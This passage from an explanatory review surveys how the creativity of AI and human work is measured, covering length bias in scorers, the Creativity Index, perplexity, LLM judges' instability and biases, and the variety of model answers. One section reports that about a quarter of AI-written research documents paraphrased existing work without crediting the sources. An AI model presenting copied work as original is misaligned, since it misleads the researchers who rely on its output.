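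The method works best when some people write long answers and some chatbots write short ones. When the two groups barely overlap in length, as is probably the case in Hubert and colleagues' data, the researcher has to assume that the effect of length among short human answers also holds for answers several times as long, and can't test this with the data.

Adjusting scores for length can also remove real differences in quality. An idea with several working parts takes more words to explain than "paint with it". If better ideas are longer for this reason, fully correcting for length takes away some of the credit they earned for quality.

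### Separating the analysis from the score

*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer remedy, a system called CreaEval that splits the judging between two language models. One model reads the answer and writes structured notes on each quality to be scored, such as originality. The other receives the notes and the scoring guide but never sees the answer, so eloquent wording shouldn't influence it directly.

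CreaEval was not trained on human ratings, but its originality scores for AUT answers reached an agreement of .74 with human scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same LLM judges reached .27 when they scored the answers directly, and a model fine-tuned on human scores reached .69.

There is much less evidence that CreaEval reduces length bias. Wang and Wu's team tested this on a different task, in which the writer works through six steps to solve a problem in an imagined future. They measured the correlation between the length of the final action plan and its score for "development". CreaEval reduced this correlation by 5.81% compared with direct scoring, which would turn a correlation of .50 into .47. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the correlation.

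Development is also a strange score to use, because it rates how detailed the plan is. Longer plans ought to do better on it, so even a scorer with no length bias would show a positive correlation between length and score. Originality would have been a better choice. The notes may also bring the bias back, since a longer answer gives the first model more to write about.

### Changing the wording on both sides

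Shortening answers and rewriting them in a common style, as Hu and colleagues did, change the answers before anyone scores them. Neither method shows how much the original wording mattered unless the same scorers also rate the originals.

A more informative experiment would give every idea a short version and a detailed one. Researchers would expand "put sand in it" with the kind of description ChatGPT gives the Zen garden, and cut ChatGPT's answer to a phrase as plain as the student's. Blind human raters and automatic scorers would then rate all the versions, but each human rater would see only one version of any idea.

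For example, suppose a scorer gives a student's idea 2.4 in the short version and 3.0 in the detailed one, and gives ChatGPT's idea 2.5 and 3.1. Detail adds 0.6 points to either idea, while the two ideas differ by only 0.1 at the same level of detail. Comparing the student's short answer with ChatGPT's detailed one would show a gap of 0.7. If human raters gave the detailed versions only 0.1 points more, most of the scorer's 0.6 would be bias. If they also gave 0.6 more, the scorer would be reproducing human taste, and the researchers would have to decide whether that taste belongs in a score for originality.

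## Whether automatic scores agree with readers of longer work

A researcher can reduce a suggested use for a fork to its core idea before scoring it, but a short story loses most of its merit when reduced like this. Stories, solutions to practical problems and research proposals also take much longer to read and rate. To score them in bulk, researchers use either an LLM judge or a formula that measures how unusual the writing is.

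### Three measures of unusual writing

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the **Creativity Index**, which measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't appear in a huge collection of web pages. For a given sequence length L, such as five words, a word counts as unique if no sequence of L or more words that includes it appears in the collection. The share of unique words is the text's L-uniqueness, and the index is the sum or average of this share over several values of L.

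An invented example is the sentence "The old clock on the wall had swallowed another of her mornings." Suppose the first six words appear together on some web page, but no sequence of five or more words that includes any of the last six appears on any page. For L = 5 and L = 6, six of the 12 words are unique, a share of .50. For L = 7, all 12 are unique, because no sequence of seven words has a match. The average over the three lengths is .67.

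**Perplexity** measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. If the probabilities of N words are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

Suppose a text begins "He seasoned the soup with" and a model gives the next three words, "salt and pepper", probabilities of .5, .5 and .8. Their perplexity is 1.7. If the last word is instead "thunder", with a probability of .0005, the perplexity is 20, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. A grammatical mistake in the same place could raise the perplexity just as much.

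**Syntactic templates** are patterns of grammar that recur across a collection of texts. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replace each word with its part of speech and look for repeated sequences of four to eight parts of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Researchers then report the share of texts with at least one common template, or how well the part-of-speech sequences compress. If a file of these sequences shrinks from 6,000 bytes to 1,000, the compression ratio is 6, and a higher ratio means more repetition.

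Shaib and colleagues say they don't offer templates as a way to detect AI text, but Lu, Sclar and colleagues offer the Creativity Index for that purpose. It separated human from machine text better than DetectGPT, which was then the strongest detector that needed no training. This is a problem for a measure of creativity, because a high score may show only that a person wrote the text.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that published human novels, poems and speeches had an index 66% higher on average than texts by models such as GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, which are now several generations old. Training models on human preferences had lowered their index by 30%, but by only 9% when close paraphrases also counted as matches, so the training seems to have changed the models' wording more than their content. Classic literature scored 22% higher than popular fiction for young adults. Lu and colleagues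 suggest that classics have more complex themes and richer language, but the gap may also exist because old-fashioned phrases are rarer on the web.

### Creative and uncreative examples in three fields

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested all three measures and an LLM judge on texts that they had already sorted into creative and uncreative. They used three fields:

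- **Writing:** 150 film plots by people counted as creative, and 150 plots by language models as uncreative.
- **Problem-solving:** Unconventional ways to do something with everyday objects counted as creative. Language models wrote the conventional solutions, and the researchers had both kinds rephrased in a consistent style.
- **Research:** The introductions of 513 papers that a major AI conference accepted counted as creative, and those of 513 rejected papers as uncreative. Reviewers had given both groups similar marks for soundness and presentation.

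The table shows each measure's result for the creative examples, then for the uncreative ones. Creative texts should have a higher Creativity Index, perplexity and judge's score, and fewer templates.

| Field | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a template | LLM judge (not all on the same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | .72, .53 | 7.0, 7.4 | 77%, 97% | 2.69, 2.02 |
| Problem-solving | .76, .75 | 14.0, 14.1 | 39%, 32% | 3.02, 2.60 |
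| Research | .71, .71 | 8.6, 8.5 | 55%, 63% | 2.84, 2.85 |

Perplexity did not separate creative from uncreative work in any field. The Creativity Index did so only in writing. That success is hard to interpret because the uncreative texts in that field were the ones written by a model, so a measure that only detected machine text would also have succeeded. The index failed in problem-solving, where the rephrasing had evened out the style, and in research, where both groups were conference papers.

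The writing labels weren't arbitrary, though, since annotators found the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. In fiction the wording is also part of the work, so a measure of wording may do better there. But Lu, Liu and colleagues also scored summaries of the same films from three websites. The index averaged .72 for Wikipedia's summaries and .65 for MoviePooper's, a difference more than a third as large as the one between people and models. The share of summaries with a template ranged from 5% to 85%.

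The index also depends on the choice of L. On one collection of web text, human writing scored .19 higher than model writing when L ran from 5 to 7, but only .09 higher when it ran from 5 to 11. Hardly any long sequence has an exact match on the web, so every text scores close to 1 at the longer lengths, and including them shrinks the difference. In the clock example, lengths 8 to 11 would each add a share of 1 and raise the average from .67 to .86. The same change would raise a sentence with shares of .25, .25 and 1 from .50 to .79, cutting the gap between the two from .17 to .07.

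Lu, Liu and colleagues tried measuring ideas instead of wording. They used a language model to pick out five core concepts from each text, then calculated the average semantic distance between the concepts. This didn't reliably separate creative from uncreative texts either, and in problem-solving both groups averaged .402.

### The judge that changed its verdict

The LLM judge in the table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best of the models Lu, Liu and colleagues tried. It had detailed scoring guides and had to reason before scoring. Its average scores differed in the right direction for writing and problem-solving, but its judgments of single texts were poor.

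The researchers asked the judge about each of 20 solutions three times. Its three verdicts agreed in only eight cases (40%), and in five of those eight they were wrong. Three coin tosses would all agree 25% of the time. With only 20 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so the study shows that a single verdict isn't dependable but can't show how unstable the judge is. In a separate check, changing one word of the question from "conventional" to "unconventional" produced contradictory judgements for about 20% of the solutions.

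Lu, Liu and colleagues also counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Three of the 150 human plots passed and none of the machine plots did, so the judge sorted 51% of plots correctly, about the same as guessing. That figure understates how well the judge's scores separate the two groups. If its average scores for the two groups follow bell curves, a cutoff of about 2.35 would sort roughly 70% correctly. However, a 4 from the judge didn't match the scoring guide's description of a 4, and finding a cutoff that works would require plots that people had already judged.

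### Rare phrases and creative phrases

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that rare wording is still some evidence of creative writing. In the study, 26 professional writers read passages of about 400 words, half from stories in *The New Yorker* and half by language models. They marked whether selected expressions made sense alone, fitted the context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions, which closely follows the standard definition of creativity.

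The researchers measured rarity with a form of perplexity based on counts of word sequences in the models' training text. When rarity rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a writer would find an expression creative nearly doubled. But the writers judged only 9% of the rarest quarter of expressions to be creative. That share is low partly because creative expressions are uncommon overall. The writers called only about 7% of all the selected expressions novel.

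Scores based on how rare the wording is can disagree with writers' judgments. "Even when you're here, you're not here" consists of very common word sequences, but a writer found it a creative way to show emotional distance. GPT-5 described someone who "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". This wording is very rare, but a writer judged that it didn't fit its context. In passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer expressions were less likely to fit the context. In the human passages, rarity made no difference to fit.

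An LLM judge did somewhat better with a narrower task. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the novel expressions in pairs of passages, and expert writers preferred the passage with more of them. The Creativity Index also predicted the experts' choices, though slightly less well. But each pair had one passage by a person and one by a model, so if the experts preferred human writing, any good detector of machine text would look like a good judge of creativity. When both passages came from models and ordinary users chose between them, the link between their choices and GPT-5's count was weaker and not quite significant (p = .054).

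### Readers and an LLM judge on 200 stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared the formulas and an LLM judge with readers' opinions. The researchers took 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. Then 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who wrote them. Llama 3.3, an open model that had written none of the stories, rated them on the same qualities. The researchers asked it about each quality separately, so that a good mark for fluency wouldn't influence its mark for originality.

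| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories similarly, except that they rated the machine stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity. The automatic judge favoured the machine stories on all 11 qualities and gave them all 5.00 for originality, so its scores didn't distinguish the five models on originality.

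Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias towards machine writing. That description fits the originality and novelty scores, where the judge's gap between the groups is several times the readers' gap, but not the overall creativity scores, where the judge's gap of 0.10 is about the same as the readers' 0.11. The main problem with the overall creativity scores is that the judge gave almost every story full marks.

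Not all LLM judges favour machine writing. In Lu, Liu and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave human film plots higher marks than machine-written ones. The judges, instructions and texts differed between studies, so nobody can assume a bias in either direction without checking each judge.

The judge also did badly at ranking the human stories. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was .23 for creativity, so the judge and the readers agreed on about 61% of pairs, ignoring ties. It was .01 for surprise, no better than chance. The readers' creativity ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's were most closely related to elaboration, much like those of the scorers that reward detail in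 short ideas.

The formulas did worse. Across all 200 stories, the Creativity Index correlated at .07 with readers' creativity ratings and no higher than .11 with their ratings of any other quality. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with most ratings, reaching −.23 for effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred predictable stories. The strongest correlation, .29, was between the compression ratio of the grammar and elaboration, so readers found stories with more repetitive grammar slightly more detailed.

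Noisy human ratings could explain some of this low correlation, as each story had only about 2.2 ratings. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at .20, the average of two has a reliability of .33. Even a perfect measure would then correlate with that average at only about .58, which is still well above the observed .07.

The readers' near tie is also less informative than it looks, because over 90% of them were native Italian speakers and the stories were available in both languages. Gemini translated the human stories into Italian and the models translated their own, so readers of the Italian versions saw only text worded by a model. Forum users wrote the human stories, while the plots that annotators preferred in 88 of 100 pairs came from films.

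Agreement can be better than this. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven LLM judges rate 200 Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, that five people had also rated. The judges' correlation with people averaged about .40 for originality on both human and machine texts. For overall creativity, it was .34 on human texts and .20 on machine texts. AGC-Judge showed a similar drop on GPT-4's stories. Showing a judge rated examples, combining several judges or having them debate didn't reliably improve agreement.

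Modarres and colleagues also built simple formulas that matched the best judge on originality, fluency and elaboration. Their originality formula includes a comparison with other texts on the same topic, which is closer to what readers mean by a fresh treatment of love or despair than checking whether the same five words appear on the web.

### Scoring the novelty of research ideas

A reader of a research proposal has to know what other researchers have already done, so Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited specialists as readers. The study compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing, one from each, with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time, no better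 than guessing.

In 298 blind reviews, 79 reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to confirm the difference in feasibility. Semantic distance showed a similar trade-off between novelty and appropriateness.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, give a reason to doubt novelty ratings of this kind. They asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents, instead of asking how novel the documents seemed. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. These documents didn't credit the original sources, and automated plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

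A reviewer who doesn't know the paper an idea was copied from will rate the idea as novel. The Creativity Index has the same weakness when it counts only exact matches, because a paraphrase can copy a whole method without repeating five words in a row. A new idea can score low if it is written in the stock phrases of research papers, because those phrases match existing text.

Si's team next tested whether the ratings changed once somebody had carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the ideas' average ratings out of 10 before and after they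 were carried out.

| Rating | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Between proposal and finished project, ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The finished projects based on AI ideas scored lower than those based on human ideas, but with 43 projects that difference could be chance. In most cases, a proposal's ratings were only weakly correlated with those of the finished project, so they were a poor guide to how it would score.

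Expected effectiveness unsurprisingly fell once there were results. The fall in novelty is more informative, because running the experiments can't make an idea less novel. The most likely explanation is that reviewers could see from the full paper and code how much of the method was familiar. The researchers who carried out human ideas spent longer on them, 113 hours on average compared with 94, but that should affect novelty less than effectiveness. The figures show that a high novelty rating for a proposal can be wrong by a whole point on average, and that the error can favour one group. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the figures don't show how good a 2026 model's ideas are.

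### A judge that favoured proposals developed with AI

LLM judges could bring a similar error into comparisons of research ideas. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) examined this in October in *Beyond Better Ideas*, using 70 one-page proposals by student teams. The teams had worked with AI on 36 proposals and without it on the other 34. Human reviewers and four LLM judges scored every proposal from 1 to 5 for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

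GPT-4.1's scores were the closest to the human panel's average, differing by 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.57 for a single human reviewer. But they correlated less well with the panel's scores than a single reviewer's did (.42 compared with .58). The AI judges generally fell furthest short of human reviewers on novelty and feasibility.

Closeness and correlation measure different things, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the panel gives three proposals 3.2, 3.6 and 4.0. A judge that gives all of them 3.6 is off by only 0.27 on average but doesn't show which is best. One that gives them 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0 is off by a full point but ranks them perfectly. Qwen 2.5 was like the first judge, with scores nearly as close to the panel's as a single reviewer's but rankings almost unrelated to the panel's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more like the second. It marked proposals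 down by 0.83 points but had the highest correlation of the four (.46).

GPT-4.1 also scored the proposals developed with AI higher, with an average of 3.90 compared with 3.76 for the others. The human panel's average was 3.605 for both groups. The disagreement was largest on how broadly an idea could apply, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and people scored them 0.16 points lower. On novelty, both scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, GPT-4.1 by 0.29 points and people by 0.19.

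The evidence for this bias is suggestive but weak. Chen and colleagues' test of whether GPT-4.1 overrated the AI-assisted proposals more than the others fell just short of significance (p = .059). The 70 proposals were first drafts and revisions from only 35 teams, so they carry less information than 70 independent proposals would. The two groups had also worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have overrated proposals on certain questions rather than proposals written with help from AI.

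A researcher could easily miss this kind of gap. GPT-4.1 matched the panel's scores better than the other three judges did, and a researcher who had checked only that agreement would have used it to compare the two groups and concluded that working with AI improved the proposals.

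## Averages, best answers and variety across answers

Even if a perfectly fair judge scored every answer in a study, the researchers would still have to choose which numbers to compare, and that choice can determine whether people or a chatbot appear more creative. They can compare average scores, the best answers, or each group's share of the top-scoring answers. Separately, they can measure how much the answers within each group differ from one another.

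### The average, the best answer and the top tenth

In this invented case, people's scores and a chatbot's scores both follow bell curves on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Expected best of 16 answers | 3.56 | 3.33 |
| Share of answers above 3.5 | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The chatbot has the better average and the worse best answer, because its answers are all about equally good. For a bell curve,

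expected best = average + m × standard deviation,

where m depends only on the number of answers. It is 1.77 for 16 answers and 2.20 for 44, so the best of 16 lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average and the best of 44 about 2.2.

Best-answer scoring therefore favours whoever gives more answers. In Domanti and colleagues' data, the students gave roughly 16 ideas and ChatGPT-4o gave roughly 44. If both had drawn their ideas from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, ChatGPT's best idea would have scored about a quarter of a point higher on average. The best of all 60 ideas would have been ChatGPT's 73% of the time (44/60).

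Researchers can remove this advantage by asking for equal numbers of answers, as Hubert and colleagues did, or by drawing 16 of the 44 answers at random. But a company that wants one good idea benefits from a tool that lists 44 in seconds, and equalising the numbers would hide that benefit.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If the scores of answers from the same chat correlate at r, the best score's expected lead over the average is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = .35, the expected lead for the best of 44 answers falls from 2.20 to 1.77 standard deviations, about the same as for the best of 16 independent answers.

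In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) care most about the best ideas, because a company can discard the rest. They started with 200 ideas from business students in 2021 for products that college students would buy for $50 or less. GPT-4 generated another 200, half of them from prompts that included six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average purchase likelihood was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49.3% for its ideas with them. GPT-4 generated 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas.

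The sevenfold lead and the lead of six to nine points describe the same ratings, though the first sounds much larger. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, a count of 35 to 5 in the top tenth implies that GPT-4's average is about one standard deviation higher. The ratio means little without the cutoff, because with that gap, the top half would contain about 2.3 times as many ideas from GPT-4 as from the students, the top tenth seven times as many and the top hundredth 20 times as many.

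The result also depends on what the raters judge. When other raters scored novelty, the students led, with 40.6% against 36.7% and 36.1%. Terwiesch and colleagues counted the ideas above the median on both novelty and purchase intent, which is close to the standard definition of creativity. The students and GPT-4 had the same number.

People picked for their high scores were partly lucky, which inflates claims about "the best humans". The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. DAT scores correlate at .73 with scores two weeks later, so the same people would average about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean on a second try. A model's average over 500 runs contains almost no luck, so the fair comparison is with people's second-try average.

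An average can also hide who benefits from AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with or without AI help. On a measure of divergent creativity, native English speakers gained from AI help at every level of the ratings, while non-native speakers gained only in about the lowest fifth.

### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

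The 151 people in Hubert and colleagues' study differ in what they know, remember and care about, while the 151 GPT-4 sessions differ mainly because the program picks its words partly at random. The human equivalent of those sessions would be one person taking the test 151 times and forgetting it after each attempt.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes repeated answers as draws from one model's distribution, and warns that counting them as participants makes the sample look larger and the result more certain than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. It recommends treating results from only a few models as a description of those models, not of AI in general.

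The size of the mistake is easy to calculate when there are several models. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + r × (n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per model and r is the correlation between answers from the same model. Suppose five models each take a test 20 times and r = .5. The design effect is 1 + .5 × 19 = 10.5, so the 100 answers carry about as much information about models in general as 9.5 independent ones. The true margin of error is more than three times what an ordinary test would report.

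The correction can't help with a single model, because one model gives no information about how models differ. Ten thousand runs would produce a tiny p-value, but it would apply only to that version of the model with that prompt and those settings. Even with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time, according to *GYROval*.

Effect sizes can mislead too. Researchers often divide the gap between two averages by the groups' combined standard deviation. If a model's average is 0.2 points higher than people's, and the standard deviation is 0.6 for people's scores and 0.1 for the model's, the effect size is 0.47. Dividing by the people's standard deviation alone gives 0.33. The model's lead looks larger in the first calculation partly because its answers are repetitive.

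*Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (Haim, Haim and colleagues, June 2026) shows how easy it is to misread a narrow spread. The researchers gave the AUT to 518 students in Austria, the United States, Singapore and Italy. They also had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer as personas based on the students' ages, nationalities, fields of study and other details. CLAUS and OCSAI scored the answers, and the researchers averaged the two scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

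The personas averaged .51 and the students .44. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was .12 for the personas and .36 for the students. But all the personas were the same model, so the narrow range shows only that changing the persona barely changed the score, not that AI systems differ less from one another than people do. Haim and colleagues included the personas only as a baseline, and they caution that automatic scorers can favour machine-written answers.

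Two answers can both score .51 and have nothing in common, so a narrow range of scores doesn't imply a narrow range of ideas. Measuring variety requires comparing the answers themselves.

### Rarity depends on who is in the pool

Rarity scoring compares answers directly, by counting how many people gave each one. Torrance's version, which *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022) describes, first collects answers from a sample of the general population and then scores a new person's ideas by how infrequent they were in that sample. *MuseScorer* (2025) gives the usual formula:

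rarity = 1 − m / N,

where m is the number of participants who gave the idea and N is the number of participants. A stricter version gives one point to an idea that only one participant had and nothing to any other. Researchers often divide a person's total by the number of ideas, so that long lists don't win automatically.

Suppose 100 people list uses for a fork. Two suggest using it as a bridge for ants, and 30 suggest painting with it. A researcher then adds the answers from 100 runs of one model to the pool. The model suggests the ant bridge in 60 runs and never suggests painting.

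| Use for a fork | Rarity among 100 people | Rarity after adding 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge for ants | 1 − 2/100 = .98 | 1 − 62/200 = .69 |
| Paint with it | 1 − 30/100 = .70 | 1 − 30/200 = .85 |

The two people who thought of the ant bridge now score below the 30 who thought of painting, although nobody changed an answer. If the researcher instead counts the model as one participant, the bridge has a rarity of 1 − 3/101, or .97.

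Leaving the model out of the pool creates the opposite problem. If the model gave the same idea in all 60 runs and that idea was rare among people, every run would get a high originality score. The sensible course is to score the model's ideas against a pool of people's ideas and report separately how often the model repeats itself.

The size of the group also matters. If one person in 100 would think of an idea, someone who gives it in a group of 30 has a 75% chance of being the only one to give it. In a group of 300, the chance is 5%.

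Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, found a similar problem with essays. Their system ranks essays by how unusual the arguments are within a collection. They recalculated one part of the score, the rarity of the argument's structure, using smaller random collections. With 30 to 50 essays, about the size of a school class, the rankings correlated at only about .5 with those from the full collection. The correlation passed .8 at around 300 essays.

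They also compared 1,375 essays by school pupils with 1,000 by AI models. The rarity of an essay's claims, measured by their distance from the five most similar claims in the collection, averaged .170 for the pupils and .037 for the models. The two groups' overall originality scores were nearly identical, at −0.015 and −0.001. But averages this close to zero would be expected if the researchers had standardised each group's scores separately, which would erase any difference between the groups. The gap in claims is therefore the more informative result.

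Counting each model as one participant can make the comparison between people and models more even. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity* (2025) pooled 24 people and 24 models and measured how much each participant's answers differed from everyone else's. People took 15 of the top 24 places, and the most and least unusual participants were both people.

### How alike the answers are

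In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers judged stories more creative and better written when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but those stories were also more similar to one another. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A* that a Penn State experiment found a similar loss of variety when people worked directly with a chatbot. It compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with AI. The human–AI pairs listed more uses for each object, about 12 compared with 10, but their ideas were more alike across the study. They also scored higher on originality, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the chatbot's long answers.

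Terwiesch and colleagues measured the variety of their product ideas as the average semantic distance between pairs of ideas in a set. Higher numbers mean more variety:

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | .773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | .763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | .757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model | .756 |
| GPT-4o, no special instructions | .679 |
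| GPT-4 of March 2023 | .585 |
| o3-mini | .495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | .452 |

Style explains little of GPT-4's gap, since 80% to 90% of it remained after a model rephrased all the ideas. Newer models usually did better than the 2023 GPT-4, but o3-mini, which repeatedly proposed desk organisers, did worse.

The last row is the most relevant to everyday use. A model writing a long list can avoid repeating its earlier ideas, but it can't do this when 100 people each ask for one idea in separate chats. The other rows may therefore overstate how much variety a model's users get between them. GPT-5.4's DAT lists, in which "quasar" recurs, are a similar case.

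Models may also be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the AUT with ten objects to 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the semantic distance between answers from models that different companies released at about the same time. The average distance fell from about .50 for the earliest models to below .40 for the latest. On 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users, it fell much less, from about .34 to just above .32. The decline appeared in all 1,000 random selections of one model per company and period.

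Patel and colleagues collected only one response per model for each object and turned each whole list of uses into one embedding. If newer models have settled on the same layout and length, some of the decline would be due to format. Their finding is compatible with the table above, because one model's list can become more varied while different companies' lists become more alike. If companies' lists keep becoming more alike, pooling several companies' models will restore less variety than it did for Terwiesch and colleagues.

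### What counts as too similar

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects to a common way of proving that models give similar answers. It re-examines a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, the river and the weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed 43 open models' answers from the same project and found the river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. The rest were a long tail of other comparisons. The answers were still very similar, but time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, and nobody had asked people the same question.

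Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above .8 as a sign of convergence because answers to unrelated questions typically score about .11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and these typically scored .70 to .72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above .8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs. The models' answers were therefore more alike than answering the same question would explain, but by much less than the original baseline suggested.

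A human baseline would be more conclusive, but it is now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot with online workers because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for short stories, smartphone slogans and AUT answers, then divided the variety of each model's answers by the variety of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal variety. All nine ratios were below 1, and the lowest was GPT-5.4's .18 on slogans.

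The size of the gap depended on the measure. On the AUT, Claude's ratio was .31 when the researchers used embeddings but .72 when they checked whether two answers named the same use. The second measure is better for judging whether ideas are the same, because embeddings also reflect wording. On it, GPT-5.4 reached .87 and Gemini .94, which is not far from the human level.

Prompts can raise variety, at least as measured with embeddings. Azad and Baten had the models answer as a mixture of 32 personality types, which increased the ratio in eight of the nine cases. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it rose from .18 to about .93. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts such as "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery" also spread the embeddings out, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts made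 individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole stayed in one shared region.

### When one good idea is enough

Variety across answers may not matter to an individual user. Someone who needs one slogan for a bake sale wants a good one, and it makes no difference to them if the chatbot would give a stranger the same slogan. For this person, the average quality of an answer is the right statistic.

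The reply is weaker when the user asks for many ideas in order to keep the best one. According to the formula for the expected quality of the best idea, a wider spread of quality then helps as much as a better average. Ideas that differ in meaning don't necessarily differ in quality, but 40 versions of a desk organiser are probably less likely to include something outstanding than 40 unrelated products.

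It fails when the idea's value depends on other people not having it, as with an advertising slogan or a business plan. Azad and Baten estimate this cost as a share of what being distinctive is worth:

cost = 1 − e^(−X × Δ),

where X is the number of other people using the same model for the same task. Δ is how much more similar the model's answers are to one another than people's answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4's slogans Δ is .331, so one other user costs 28% of the value of being distinctive and ten cost 96%. With the personality mixture, Δ falls to about .03 and ten other users cost about 26%. These percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula treats a difference in average similarity as the chance that two slogans clash. The general point survives, since each additional user makes a clash more likely.

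If people's answers vary more than AI's only because people have more bad ideas, society loses little when AI leaves those ideas out. In October 2026, Moon and colleagues tested whether this is so, using college admissions essays, AUT answers and advice on a problem between roommates. They treated each person's set of uses for an object as one unit, so that people who listed many uses weren't counted several times. On all three tasks, people's answers fell about 1.0 to 1.3 standard units further outside the common clusters than GPT-5 mini's.

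Using many models didn't close the gap, which was 1.5 against 66 models that each gave ten uses for a brick. Those answers came from Patel and colleagues' work, so the two studies are not independent evidence of sameness.

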